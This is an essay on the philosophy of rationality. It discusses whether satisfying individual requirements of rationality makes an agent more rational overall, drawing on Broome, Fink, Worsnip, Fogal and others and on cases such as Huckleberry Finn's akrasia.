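# Whether meeting each requirement of rationality makes an agent more rational overall

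## Requirements of rationality and the property of being rational

In philosophy and decision theory, rationality is a standard for a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences. Someone who believes that the shop is open and also believes that it is closed falls short of this standard. So does someone who intends to catch the early train and believes that she will miss it unless she sets an alarm, but does not intend to set one. Philosophers usually state the standard as a list of requirements, such as not holding contradictory beliefs and intending the means to one's ends. Decision theorists have their own list, which covers degrees of belief and preferences among gambles.

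John Broome's *Rationality*, a 2010 handbook chapter, separates the requirements of rationality from the property of being rational, which people have to a greater or lesser degree. Broome allows that a person may become less rational overall by satisfying one of the listed requirements, which gives us reason to doubt the natural assumption that each one she satisfies makes her more rational. Being rational is also different from behaving well, since a perfectly rational person can still have monstrous aims.

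### Two senses of "rationality requires"

Broome starts from the sentence "Beauty requires hard work," which gives a necessary condition for having the property of beauty, or for having more of it. By contrast, "The law requires you not to defraud people" reports one of the rules that have the law as their source.

"Rationality requires" can be read on either model. On the model of beauty, which Broome calls the property sense, rationality requires you to be alive, because the dead are not rational. Hardly anyone would say that, which Broome takes as a sign that we normally read the phrase on the model of the law. He calls this the source sense. In this sense, rationality requires you to intend means to your ends, to avoid contradictory beliefs, and to intend to do what you believe you ought to do (a requirement called enkrasia; violating it is akrasia), but it does not require you to stay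 alive. From here on, "requirement of rationality" means a requirement in the source sense.

The two senses also differ in more ordinary cases. In *Requirements*, Broome (2007) supposes that prudence requires you to go to the office today and also requires you, if you go, to wear your suit. Nobody could do everything that prudence requires here without wearing a suit. But if you have gone hiking in the mountains instead, it would be odd to claim that prudence requires you to wear a suit, which will not keep you warm if the weather turns. Similarly, a man who camps in the street on a Thursday night breaks the law against camping in the street at any time, not a separate law about Thursdays. The logical consequences of a source's requirements are not automatically requirements too. Any ranking of people by the requirements they satisfy depends on this, because otherwise one night's camping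 could count as any number of offences.

An agent may also be more rational overall if she violates a requirement. In Broome's example, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to hand over an escaped slave, and he may be more rational overall if he does not intend to. An agent who violates a requirement is not fully rational, but satisfying it would not necessarily have made her more rational.

### Ranking states of mind

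Broome defines the property of being rational in terms of the requirements of rationality. A person is fully rational if and only if she violates none of the requirements that apply to her. For people who fall short of this, he compares two possible states, A and B, in which a person is under the same requirements. She is more rational in A if she satisfies everything there that she satisfies in B and something else besides (comparison by inclusion). She may also be more rational in A because the requirements she satisfies there are together more important than the ones she satisfies in B (comparison by importance). Comparison by importance needs a scale, and Broome assumes that we have an intuitive one. He concedes that it is very indeterminate, so the resulting ordering is "very partial" and leaves many pairs of states unranked. A person counts as rational if her state is high enough in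 the ordering, even if she is not fully rational, and as irrational if it is low enough. What counts as high enough is vague and depends on context.

Our intuitions can leave much open about how requirements of rationality compare. Suppose there are three requirements, X, Y and Z, and we intuitively rank X above each of Y and Z. We may still have no intuition about how Y compares with Z, or how X compares with Y and Z together.

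| One state satisfies | The other satisfies | More rational state | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | X | the first | inclusion |
| X | Y | the first | importance |
| X | Y and Z | no answer | the scale gives out |

Broome's ordering does not rank states by how many requirements they satisfy. In the last row, the second state satisfies two requirements and the first satisfies one, but the second is not more rational.

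If every combination is possible, three requirements allow eight states and 28 pairs of states. Inclusion settles 19 of the pairs. The two judgements of importance settle six more, provided that a requirement satisfied in both states cancels out, and the remaining three are unsettled. The share that inclusion settles falls quickly as the list grows, to about 11 per cent with ten requirements, and Broome thinks the real list may be very long.

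It follows from the definition that if a person comes to satisfy one more requirement, however trivial, and nothing else changes, she is more rational than she was. Whether she has become more rational is an open question only if satisfying that requirement affects whether she satisfies others or changes which requirements apply to her.

Disturbance is easy to construct out of requirements that Broome accepts. A woman believes that she ought to testify at a trial. She also believes that she ought not to testify, and so far she has no intention either way. Take three requirements:

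- not to believe that she ought to testify without intending to testify;
- not to believe that she ought not to testify without intending not to testify;
- not to intend to testify while also intending not to.

At the start she satisfies only the ban on contradictory intentions. If she forms the intention to testify, she satisfies one more requirement without violating any other, so she is more rational by inclusion. If she then adds the intention not to testify, she satisfies the requirement tied to her second belief but violates the ban on contradictory intentions. We can tell whether this last step made her more or less rational only by judging how important the two requirements are. Most people would presumably say it made her less rational. She would do better to give up one of the two beliefs, since she could then satisfy all three requirements.

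Julian Fink, in *A constitutive account of 'rationality requires'*, explains requirements of rationality in terms of degrees of coherence, rather than explaining the property of being rational in terms of requirements. Roughly, rationality requires something of you when your failing to do it, given your rational capacities, necessarily explains why your coherence is below the maximum. Even on this account, correcting a violation need not make you more coherent overall. The violation guarantees that you are less than fully coherent, but whatever you do to correct it may reduce your coherence elsewhere.

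### When the requirements themselves change

Broome's definition of "more rational" covers states in which you are under the same requirements. His 2007 paper gives the formal apparatus for states in which your requirements differ. There, a possible world is a complete way things might be, including what goes on in your mind. For each world *w*, *R*(*w*) is the set of propositions that rationality requires of you at *w*. The function *R* is the code of rationality. You are fully rational at *w* if and only if every proposition in *R*(*w*) is true at *w*.

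Let *w* be the actual world, and let *v* be a world where everything in *R*(*w*) is true. At *v* you do everything that rationality requires of you at *w*. But whether you are fully rational at *v* depends on *R*(*v*), which the framework allows to differ from *R*(*w*). You could therefore satisfy every requirement you are actually under and still not be fully rational, because you would be under different requirements at *v*.

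Broome gives the example of a person prone to irrational doubts about whether he has locked the door. Rationality may require him to ignore any doubt he has about the door, because it is likely to be irrational. If he were rational, he would not be prone to irrational doubts, so any doubt he did have would be rational, and rationality might require him to take notice of it. By ignoring his doubts, he satisfies the requirement he is actually under but does something he would not do if he were rational.

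The story needs more detail to yield the formal result. Suppose that the man trains himself to ignore his doubts, and that the training also cures him of the groundless ones but leaves him with the habit of ignoring doubts. One evening he has a well-founded doubt, because he remembers the key still lying on the table, and he ignores that too. Ignoring it would have been right for him before he was cured, but it now violates a requirement that did not apply to him then. A rule that suits a flawed mind may well be wrong for a sound one. Broome considers blocking such cases by stipulating that the requirements are the same at every world, but he sees no need to.

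### Wide and narrow scope

How much requirements of rationality vary with a person's circumstances depends on how we state them. Many are conditional, such as "if you intend an end, intend the means" and "if you believe you ought to do something, intend to do it." A conditional requirement can be read in two ways.

- Narrow scope: if *p*, then rationality requires that *q*. In the code, *q* belongs to *R*(*w*) at every world where *p* is true.
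- Wide scope: rationality requires that (if *p* then *q*). In the code, the whole conditional belongs to *R*(*w*) at every world.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) illustrates the difference with Ava, an environmental activist who has come to believe that she ought to extinguish all human life. She is akratic if she does not intend to do it. On the narrow reading of enkrasia, her belief means that she is required to intend to extinguish human life, and she can satisfy this requirement only by forming that intention. On the wide reading, rationality requires her not to hold the belief while lacking the intention, so she can comply by forming the intention or by dropping the belief.

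Ava's case makes the wide reading attractive, since it is hard to accept that a crazy belief could, by itself, make rationality require a murderous intention. Defenders of the narrow reading reply that forming an intention because you believe you ought to act is sensible, while dropping a belief merely because you lack the matching intention looks like rationalisation, and the wide reading treats the two alike. Many wide-scopers answer that separate requirements govern which attitudes you may base on which others. The woman with contradictory beliefs about testifying gives Broome another argument for the wide reading. On the narrow reading, rationality requires her to intend to testify, requires her to intend not to, and forbids her to intend both, so she cannot meet all three requirements. Those requirements also don't include the sensible remedy, which is to give up a belief.

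Broome does not think that the wide reading suits every rule. British law requires you to drive on the left if you are in Britain. Read with wide scope, that law would apply to everyone, and a driver in France would comply with it by being outside Britain. Intuitively, he is avoiding the law instead. A ranking based on wide-scope requirements would similarly count someone with no ends as satisfying the requirement to intend the means to her ends.

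The choice of scope affects whether two states can be ranked. On the narrow reading, Ava is under different requirements when she has her belief than when she lacks it, so Broome's definition of "more rational" does not apply to the pair. On the wide reading, the requirement applies in both states, so they can be compared.

Broome argues that the choice between narrow and wide scope makes no difference to *full* rationality. If two codes differ only in that one contains a conditional requirement in its narrow form and the other contains it in its wide form, you violate either form exactly when *p* is true and *q* is false. You are therefore fully rational at the same worlds under both codes. It would follow that we cannot settle the dispute over scope by asking who is fully rational.

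Fink, in *The Property of Rationality*, disputes that last step. He accepts the theorem (the first two printed versions of the proof contained an error, which he says Broome later corrected) but denies that it supports the methodological point. The theorem compares codes that are otherwise alike, and swapping a wide requirement for a narrow one may change other things in the code. Suppose the code also contains a linking rule that whenever rationality requires *q*, it also requires *r*. Consider someone of whom *p* and *q* are true and *r* is false. With the narrow form, *p* makes *q* a requirement, and the linking rule then makes *r* a requirement, which she violates. With the wide form, rationality requires only that if *p* then *q*, which is true of her. Since nothing makes *q* by itself a requirement, the linking rule does not apply and she can be fully rational.

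In Fink's example, you believe that you ought to give up smoking, and you do not believe the opposite. You also believe that if you talk to Simon, a passionate smoker and master of persuasion, you will at once come to believe that it is not the case that you ought to give up. You intend to talk to him anyway. The linking rule, which Fink calls Safety, is that if rationality requires you not to have some belief, it also requires you not to intend anything that you believe would give you that belief. Under the narrow ban on contradictory beliefs, rationality requires you not to hold the opposite belief because of the one you already have. Safety then forbids you to intend the conversation, so you are not fully rational. Under the wide ban, Safety does not forbid this intention.

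How much this example proves depends on Safety. Fink supports Safety by analogy with morality, which plausibly requires you not to seek out a conversation that you expect to turn you into a racist. He also limits it to the period in which the ban on the belief is in force, and it is not obvious that the ban outlasts a conversation in which Simon talks you out of your old view completely. Safety is also somewhat odd because, with narrow scope, it counts going to hear an argument that you expect to find convincing as a lapse of rationality. Still, the general point does not need Safety. Broome's equivalence holds for codes in which no requirement brings another into force. If a code does have such links, changing the scope can change which people are fully rational.

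### Structural and substantive rationality

All the requirements so far concern how a person's attitudes fit with one another. Philosophers call this structural rationality. Many also recognise substantive rationality, which is responding correctly to one's reasons, including one's evidence. A man who bets his life savings on a horse, or who believes in astrology, may have attitudes that fit together. If we call him irrational, we probably mean that he has strong reasons against the bet or no good evidence for the belief.

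Alex Worsnip argues in *Fitting Things Together* (2021) that substantive and structural rationality are both genuine and that neither reduces to the other. He supports this with an example of two brothers, which Daniel Fogal describes in *When Things Fail to Fit Together*. Tom believes that he is Superman and that Superman can fly, but he has tried to fly several times and is convinced that he can't. His older brother Tim shares the first two beliefs and concludes that he himself can fly. Tim has two beliefs that go dramatically against his evidence, while Tom has only one, but Tim's beliefs are consistent and Tom's are not. Worsnip judges that Tom is less substantively irrational and Tim less structurally irrational.

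Suppose Tom becomes like Tim, so that he satisfies a requirement he used to violate but responds less well to his evidence. Whether he is now more rational overall depends on which requirements count as requirements of rationality. If only structural requirements count, he is more rational as long as he still satisfies all the ones he satisfied before, since he now satisfies those and one more. If requirements to respect one's evidence also count, he has exchanged one failure for another, and only a judgement about which failure matters more could determine whether he is more rational overall.

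Broome would leave the evidence off the list. In a later handbook chapter, *Reasons and rationality*, he holds that a person's rationality depends only on her mind, so two people with exactly the same other mental properties are equally rational. He imagines someone who ought to turn left but firmly believes, on strong and misleading evidence, that she ought to turn right, and remarks that nobody outside philosophy would call it rational for her to turn left. What a person's reasons require, however, can depend on the world. If her hotel is on fire and the window is the only way out, her reasons require her to jump, but she is not irrational to stay in bed if she has no idea of the fire.

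Defenders of substantive rationality reply that it requires people to respond only to the reasons that their evidence makes available, and the sleeping guest has no such reason to jump. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Broome's restriction is much less popular among epistemologists, whose orthodox view is that a person who ignores her evidence is to that extent not rational. The disagreement may be partly about the meaning of "rational", since nobody in it denies that Tim's new belief is a bad one.

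Fogal instead criticizes the idea that coherence consists in violating no requirements. He gives the brothers a sister, Tam, who believes that Superman can fly and that he loves pasta, and who has no other interest in him. Neither her beliefs nor Tim's conflict, but Tim's support one another while hers are a random collection. Fogal thinks a ranking based on violations misses something because it puts the two level. He would replace requirements with pressures of varying strength that attitudes exert for or against one another. This allows for degrees *within* a single failing, whereas Broome's ordering has only satisfaction and violation. Worsnip objects that such pressure would often push people with bad beliefs to add more bad beliefs. For example, someone who thinks he is Superman and has never considered whether he can fly would be under pressure to believe that he can. Fogal accepts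 that there is pressure, conditional on the man's considering the question, but denies that he is irrational until then.

### The axioms of probability and preference

Decision theorists state their requirements as axioms. The first set governs credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). A person's credences are probabilistically coherent if they obey three rules.

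- No credence is less than 0.
- A logical truth, such as "it will rain or it won't", has credence 1.
- If two propositions cannot both be true, the credence that one or the other is true is the sum of the credences in each.

The axioms therefore require that the credences in a proposition and its negation add up to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that it will rain and 0.41 that it will not violates them, because the total is 1.01. The axioms don't determine which credence to change, much as the wide-scope requirement doesn't determine whether Ava should form the intention or drop the belief. The evidence may not determine this either. The Stanford entry describes a case in which the evidence permits a credence of either 0.6 or 0.61 in a proposition, and so either 0.4 or 0.39 in its negation. If a person's credences are 0.61 and 0.4, her evidence permits each one, but together they violate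 the axioms.

The second set belongs to expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, and governs preferences among options, including gambles.

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a gamble that gives A with some probability, and otherwise C, to a gamble that gives B with the same probability, and otherwise C. The shared chance of C makes no difference.
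- Continuity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, there is some gamble between A and C that she likes exactly as much as B. No outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else.

An agent who satisfies all four chooses as if she had assigned a number to every outcome and then picked the gamble with the highest probability-weighted average.

Whether each axiom is a requirement of rationality is a further question. The Stanford entry treats most violations of the probability axioms, and circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), as plausible cases of structural irrationality. Completeness is a different sort of demand. *A Broomean Model of Rationality and Reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden 2019) formalizes Broome's account and distinguishes three structural types of requirement: consistency, completeness and closedness. The ban on contradictory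 beliefs is naturally a consistency requirement. Transitivity looks like a closedness requirement, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C.

Meeting one type of requirement can lead an agent to violate another. An agent can meet a consistency requirement by giving up an attitude, but she can meet completeness only by acquiring the preferences she lacks, and each new preference could violate transitivity or independence. Suppose someone prefers A to B and B to C, and has no view on A against C. She could complete her preferences by coming to prefer C to A, but they would then be cyclic and violate transitivity.

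### Three questions

Conduct needs a measure separate from rationality, because a person can be rational without doing what her reasons require, or the reverse. In *Reasons and rationality* Broome imagines a demon who will destroy the world unless you hold some contradictory beliefs. Your reasons taken together may then require you to hold them, and if you do, you are not fully rational. He also describes a homeowner who fills in the form, pays the premium and believes that her house is insured. She has not read the clause that excludes cedar shingle roofs, and her house has one. If she never makes a claim, her mind may be exactly like that of a neighbour whose policy is valid. If so, the two are equally rational, but only the neighbour has done what her reasons required.

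Any case in which an agent comes to satisfy a requirement therefore raises three separate questions:

1. Is the agent more rational in one respect? That is, does it now satisfy a requirement that it would otherwise violate?
2. Is the agent more rational overall, once we count everything it satisfies and violates and weigh the importance of each?
3. Is its conduct better? For a person, better conduct means acting more nearly as her reasons call for, and whether she has any reason to be coherent is itself in dispute. For an artificial agent the measure may be the purpose that its designers have stated.

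Suppose Ava believes she ought to extinguish human life, and she resolves her akrasia by forming the intention to do it. She becomes more rational in one respect, and more rational overall if nothing else in her mind has changed. If she acts on the intention, her conduct could hardly be worse. On the wide-scope reading, giving up the belief instead would also make her more rational in one respect, and more rational overall under the same condition, but it would not lead her to kill anyone.

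## Huckleberry Finn: acting against one's own judgement

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck travels down the Mississippi with Jim, a man who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Miss Watson, who legally owns him, and that stealing is wrong. He also believes in being loyal to his friends, but thinks property rights outweigh loyalty, so he concludes that he ought to turn Jim in. When the chance comes, he is very reluctant, largely because he has come to see Jim as a person, and he lets it pass.

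Broome takes the case from Nomy Arpaly's *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003). In his simplified version, Huck believes he ought to hand Jim over but does not intend to. Huck treats Jim far better than he would have if he had followed his judgement. It is harder to settle whether he is also more rational, and the philosophers who think he may be have quite different reasons.

### What enkrasia requires

Broome's full statement of enkrasia, the requirement to intend what you believe you ought to do, has three conditions. Applied to Huck, rationality requires that, if

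1. he believes that he himself ought to hand Jim over, and
2. he believes that if he intended to hand Jim over, he would do so because of that intention, and
3. he believes that if he did not intend to, he would not do so, because he lacked the intention,

then he intends to hand Jim over.

Huck must have all these attitudes at the same time. The first condition is about Huck's own duty, so a belief that the sheriff ought to arrest Jim would not require Huck to intend anything. The second and third require, in effect, that Huck thinks the matter is up to him. John Brunero explains in *Rational Akrasia* (2013) that they are included because you may sensibly not intend something that you expect to do anyway, or that you would fail to do even if you intended to.

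The second condition could matter for Twain's Huck, who sets off to report Jim but cannot get the words out when two armed men question him. If he now believes that his nerve would fail every time, he doesn't meet the condition, so he doesn't violate the requirement by not intending to report Jim. The discussion below assumes that Huck thinks he could do it.

Not everyone accepts that enkrasia is a requirement of rationality. Broome thinks it is crucially important because it carries the results of our deliberation into our intentions. But he admits that it does not seem to be the same kind of requirement as the ban on contradictory beliefs, perhaps because satisfying it can take a difficult act of will. Andrew Reisner argues that the principle in its classic form may not be a requirement of rationality. Broome's *Enkrasia* (2013) offers a more precise formulation, which he says turned out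 to be complicated.

Ralph Wedgwood, in *Akrasia and Uncertainty* (2013), objects that failing to intend what you believe you ought to do is guaranteed to be irrational only if you are certain of the full story about what you ought to do. For example, a doctor who believes she ought to prescribe a certain drug may rationally choose a milder one because the first would be fatal if she were wrong. Huck might be in a similar position if he had some doubt about slavery. If he thought there was even a modest chance that handing Jim over would be a terrible wrong, he could believe that he ought to do it and still be rational not to intend it. He would then violate no requirement, so there would be no violation for other gains to outweigh.

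### Weighing Huck's violations

Broome assumes that Huck does violate enkrasia. He explains in only one sentence how Huck might still be more rational overall without the intention, which is that perhaps the intention would entail conflicts among Huck's deeply held moral beliefs. He doesn't say which beliefs, or how an intention would make them conflict. But the intention has to make Huck less rational in some way, since otherwise forming it would make him more rational by inclusion.

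Suppose Huck also believes that he ought to stand by Jim and that he ought to keep his promise not to tell on him. He now intends to do both. If he came to intend to hand Jim over, he would give up those two intentions but keep the beliefs behind them, so he would correct one violation of enkrasia and commit two others. The weights below are invented for illustration. Broome assigns none, and he does not say that importance adds up this way.

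| Requirement | Weight | Huck holds back | Huck intends to hand Jim over | Huck drops the belief that he ought to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To intend to hand Jim over, if he believes he ought to | 4 | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| To intend to stand by Jim, if he believes he ought to | 3 | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
| To intend to keep his promise, if he believes he ought to | 2 | satisfied | violated | satisfied |
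| Total weight of violations | | 4 | 5 | 0 |

With these weights, Huck is more rational if he holds back than if he follows his judgement. The result reverses if the first weight rises above 5. It also reverses if Huck decides that a promise to help a runaway does not bind him, because the third row then no longer applies and the intention counts only 3 against him. If no combination of other requirements could outweigh enkrasia about handing Jim over, Huck could never be more rational for holding back.

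All three rows are instances of the same requirement, so it is hard to justify weighting them in any particular way. If we weigh them equally, holding back is more rational, with one violation against two, but only because we listed loyalty and the promise as separate beliefs. If Huck had a single belief that he ought to protect Jim, each option would involve one violation. We could instead give more weight to the beliefs Huck holds more deeply, which would fit Broome's phrase "deeply held", but his chapter has no rule for doing so.

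A further problem is that, in Arpaly's description, Huck thinks loyalty counts for something but property rights outweigh it. He therefore doesn't believe that he ought, all things considered, to stand by Jim, and enkrasia does not require him to intend what he thinks he has only some reason to do. So the second row may disappear as well. Broome's verdict fits a Huck whose beliefs about what he ought to do really conflict, but it is much less secure for one who has weighed the considerations and reached a conclusion.

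Broome also says that a person's attitude is irrational if she would be more rational without it, and that an act is irrational if the attitude behind it is. With the weights in the table, the intention to hand Jim over would be irrational, even though forming it would bring Huck into line with his judgement. The judgement is irrational too, since without it he would violate none of the three requirements.

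### Emily and the reasons she leaves out

Arpaly bases her own argument on reasons. She presents the case of Emily in a 2000 article, and *acting rationally* (2019), an essay on her argument, retells it. Emily is a doctoral student in chemistry whose best judgement is that she should continue, but she is dissatisfied and has little motivation. In Arpaly's telling, these feelings are a response to good reasons for leaving, such as that the research does not suit her talents. Emily notices these things but ignores them when she deliberates. One day she quits on impulse and thinks she is irrational for doing so.

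Emily acts against her judgement, but her judgement was a poor guide to what she had reason to do. If she had stayed, she would have gone on neglecting many of her own reasons to follow a conclusion that left them out. Arpaly thinks that in some cases like this, following one's judgement would be significantly irrational and going against it only trivially so. Richard Chappell quotes her on this in his blog post *Rational Akrasia* (2009) and adds a starker case. A new mother, in a bout of depression, judges that her baby will ruin her life and that she ought to abandon it, but she is deeply attached to the child and cannot bring herself to do it. Chappell thinks she acts far more rationally than if she had followed her judgement.

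Chappell explains that Arpaly distinguishes an account of rationality from an instruction manual. An account can include truths about a person that she could not use as instructions. For example, it may be best for you not to think of an elephant, but you can't set out to do that. Arpaly denies that she is advising people to ignore their judgement, and such advice would be hard to follow. If Emily accepted it and decided to leave, she would have changed her mind about what she ought to do, so leaving would no longer be akratic.

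Broome's claim about Huck is about coherence and Arpaly's is about reasons, so the two can support different conclusions if the details of the case change. Suppose all of Huck's moral beliefs supported slavery and his sympathy for Jim were an isolated feeling. Forming the intention would then satisfy enkrasia without conflicting with any other belief about what he ought to do, so on Broome's ordering he would be more rational to form it. But Jim would still be a person and a friend, and if Huck's reluctance were a response to that, Arpaly's argument would still apply.

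Emily's case distinguishes the two accounts even without such changes. Quitting doesn't fit any other belief she has about what she ought to do. On a list of purely structural requirements, she violates enkrasia by quitting and seems to satisfy no additional requirement, so she is less rational than if she had stayed. That may count against the list, but it may equally show that Emily responds well to her reasons without being more coherent.

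According to Edward Hinchman's *Rational requirements and 'rational' akrasia* (2012), Arpaly also engages with Michael Smith's broader conception of coherence, which covers all of a person's mental states. Brunero similarly reads the main example in *Unprincipled Virtue* as one in which acting against one's judgement makes one's beliefs and desires more coherent overall. On that broader conception, Emily's wish for work that suits her could count in favour of leaving, and leaving might make her more coherent as well.

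### Does more coherence make akrasia rational?

Robert Audi had already argued in 1990 that akrasia can be rational because it can fit a person's outlook as a whole. In his example, which Brunero sets out, John is a committed retributivist who believes he ought to keep his daughter at home on Saturday night because she was talking on the phone when she should have been studying. When he is about to tell her, he sees how upset she will be, so he settles for a stern rebuke and lets her go. He still believes he ought to have punished her, but doing so would have gone against his desires not to be hurtful and not to provoke her to rebel. Audi concludes that John's leniency is rational on balance, although it clashes with his judgement.

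Brunero first sets aside Audi's remark that John has good reasons to be lenient, because the dispute is about coherence. Someone who believes he ought to take the day off but goes to the office has incoherent attitudes, even if he ought in fact to go to the office.

Brunero then grants that John may be more rational in being lenient than he would have been in punishing his daughter. It doesn't follow that John's akrasia is rational, since both courses could be irrational, with leniency merely less so. Audi also overlooks that John could stop believing he ought to punish her, which would fit the rest of his outlook just as well and wouldn't clash with anything. Brunero compares John to a driver who has parked on a railway line with a train approaching, and who can either go forward safely or reverse over your dog. If he reverses, it is a poor defence to say that escaping the train mattered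 more than the dog.

This is a good reply to Audi, but it does not refute Broome's claim about Huck. Broome says that Huck violates a requirement, so he already accepts that Huck is not fully rational. His claim compares Huck as he is with Huck as he would be if he formed the intention, and the existence of a third, better state does not affect that comparison. Brunero makes the same point about Arpaly, whose claim he does not dispute because she too says only that akrasia can be *more* rational.

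Part of the disagreement with Audi may be about what "rational" means. An akratic person could count as rational in Broome's sense, since her state need only rank high enough in his ordering. Brunero is asking for more than that: a case in which having the akratic combination of attitudes does not make someone fall short of what rationality requires.

### Jack and Jill

Brunero thinks there are such cases and gives two. In one, Jack, like John, believes that he ought to punish his daughter, and this belief fits badly with much else that he thinks and wants. But he also believes that he lacks sufficient evidence for the belief, and he knows that he can't get rid of it. Reviewing the arguments would not help. Therapy might, but he has to decide now. He is like a driver on the railway line who can get off only by reversing because the car's forward gear has failed.

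If Jack decides not to punish his daughter, he has the combination of attitudes that enkrasia prohibits. Brunero grants that Jack is not fully rational, since he holds a belief that he thinks his evidence does not support. This is close to epistemic akrasia, which Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio define in *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia* as believing something while believing that rationality forbids you to believe it, or not believing something while believing that rationality requires you to believe it. But Brunero thinks that only Jack's belief is irrational, and that his decision is a rational way of coping with a belief he cannot give up. Similarly, a squash player who knows that he cannot control his anger may do well to leave the court without shaking his opponent's hand, although a fully rational player would stay and shake it.

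Broome could accept nearly all of this and still say that Jack violates enkrasia. On his view Jack would have two failings, the belief and the akrasia, but might still be more rational overall for not following through. The two views differ on cases where following through would not lead to any other violation. Brunero mentions people with obsessive compulsive disorder, who may believe that they really ought to check the stove once more while recognising that the belief is unreasonable. Suppose a man resists such a belief, and intending to check would not lead him to violate any other requirement. By Broome's definition he would be more rational if he intended to check, because he would satisfy enkrasia without violating anything further. That seems wrong, and Brunero seems right that he is not irrational to resist.

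Broome might reply that rationality also requires us not to intend what we believe we have no good reason to do. The man would violate this requirement by intending to check, so the ordering would no longer automatically favour checking, and the result would again depend on the weights.

Brunero's second case is Jill. She believes that she ought to register for a conference and does not intend to. An eccentric billionaire then offers her a large reward for keeping exactly this combination of attitudes, and she comes to believe that she ought to keep it. Two wide-scope requirements seem to apply to her:

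- R1: if she believes she ought to register, she intends to register.
- R2: if she believes she ought to have the combination (believing she ought to register and not intending to), she has it.

If Jill has the belief about the combination (*D*), R2 requires the combination and R1 rules it out. She can satisfy both only by giving up *D*, so together they seem to entail that rationality requires her not to have *D*. But *D* does not seem irrational, given the billionaire's offer. Brunero infers that R1 and R2 cannot both be genuine requirements. He defends R2 and holds that in such cases it may be rational to go against one's judgement about what to do.

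Broome can resist the inference because he denies that whatever follows from a set of requirements is itself a requirement. He can therefore accept R1 and R2 without accepting a separate requirement not to have *D*. He would still have to say that Jill cannot be fully rational while she has *D*, however good her grounds for it. Some will find that hard to believe, though it is not much stranger than his example of a demon who will destroy the world unless you hold contradictory beliefs. Jack would then be the more difficult case for him.

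### Giving up the judgement

Most people in Huck's position would do best to drop the belief. Not having the belief was the only state in the table without a violation. Chappell similarly says of his own cases that people with foolish explicit judgements are more rational when they fail to act on them, and would be even more rational without those judgements.

Hinchman builds his account around this possibility. He denies that akrasia can ever be rational, but thinks its defenders have misdescribed a genuine insight. The insight is that when you find you aren't following through on a judgement, you can treat that failure as a basis for abandoning the judgement. He calls this reasoning "upstream", from the missing intention back to the judgement, as opposed to "downstream", from the judgement to the intention. Abandoning a judgement counts as reasoning if you do it because you reasonably mistrust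 the judgement, but not if you forget it or drop it out of confusion or perversity. Emily's long dissatisfaction could give her grounds for such mistrust, and so could Huck's reluctance in his case.

Hinchman also thinks that the possibility of abandoning one's judgement undermines Arpaly's comparison. Arpaly asks whether following one's judgement is more rational than not following it, which takes the judgement as given. Once the agent can abandon the judgement, any argument that following it would be less rational is an argument for abandoning it. Deliberation can't lead her to keep the judgement and act against it.

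This seems right about deliberation, but Broome and Arpaly are comparing Huck's possible states from outside, which they can do whether or not he could choose between them. The comparison is most useful when the person cannot reach the best state or does not know that it is the best. Twain's Huck blames himself for his weakness, and it does not occur to him that his reluctance might count against his judgement.

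Brunero discusses a version of John in a similar position, who could revise his belief but sees no rational basis for doing so, because he wrongly thinks it fits well with everything else he believes and wants. Brunero does not rest his case on this John, who could still discover his mistake and who, as he sees it, would gain little coherence by being lenient. Huck is probably more like this John than like Jack. He has no belief that his judgement lacks support, so he can't cite one, and Brunero's defence of Jack does not extend to him. Huck violates enkrasia, as Broome says, and the remaining defence is that following through on his judgement would be worse.

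### Pressures instead of requirements

Fogal, in *Rational Requirements and the Primacy of Pressure*, takes Jack as evidence against strict structural requirements in general, meaning requirements whose violation is itself what makes you irrational. He argues that every candidate has counterexamples, which we can usually construct by adding attitudes. If someone also believes that one of her attitudes is defective, or has further attitudes that conflict with it, the supposed requirement no longer identifies what is wrong with her.

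Fogal also thinks that lists of requirements lead to over-counting. Suppose someone believes *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, but also believes *r*, and that if *r* then not *q*. If she has no view about *q*, she fails to draw two conclusions. Her four beliefs are also jointly inconsistent, so a list that included all three faults would count her as irrational three times, which Fogal thinks is too many. The count of Huck's violations is open to a similar complaint, since it changed when we merged two of his beliefs.

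Fogal would replace requirements with pressures. One of his principles is that if you believe it would be good in some way to do something, there is at least some pressure on you to intend it. The pressure depends on how good you think the action would be and how confident you are. This principle applies to beliefs of Huck's that enkrasia leaves out. His belief in loyalty puts pressure on him not to hand Jim over, even if he thinks property rights outweigh loyalty, and so does his unspoken belief that Jim is a full person.

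A pressure can fail to prevail because another pressure opposes it, as when Huck's loyalty counters the pressure from his belief about stealing, or because something undermines it. If you believe that a friend is a habitual liar, you are under less pressure to believe what he tells you, even if nothing else suggests that it is false. Jack's belief that he lacks evidence seems to weaken the pressure to punish his daughter in the same way, perhaps to nothing, so Fogal can agree with Brunero that Jack is not irrational to hold back. The same would go for the man who resists checking the stove.

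On Fogal's view, being structurally rational means doing what the overall balance of pressure supports, and doing it in the right way. He works out what a person is required to do from this overall balance, whereas Broome starts with requirements and works out from them how rational someone is overall. If nothing opposes or undermines the pressure from your belief that you ought to do something, you are required to intend to do it. Normally nothing does, which explains why enkrasia looks like a law.

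But the balance of pressures does not always favor one response. Fogal supposes that Tom, the brother who thinks he is Superman but can't fly, is about equally confident in each of his three conflicting beliefs. Any two of them put pressure on him to revise the third, so we can say only that he is required not to hold all three. Fogal thinks conflicts among attitudes often end this way. He says only that the pressures on Huck conflict and that neither seems decisive on its own, and does not claim that Huck is more rational for protecting Jim.

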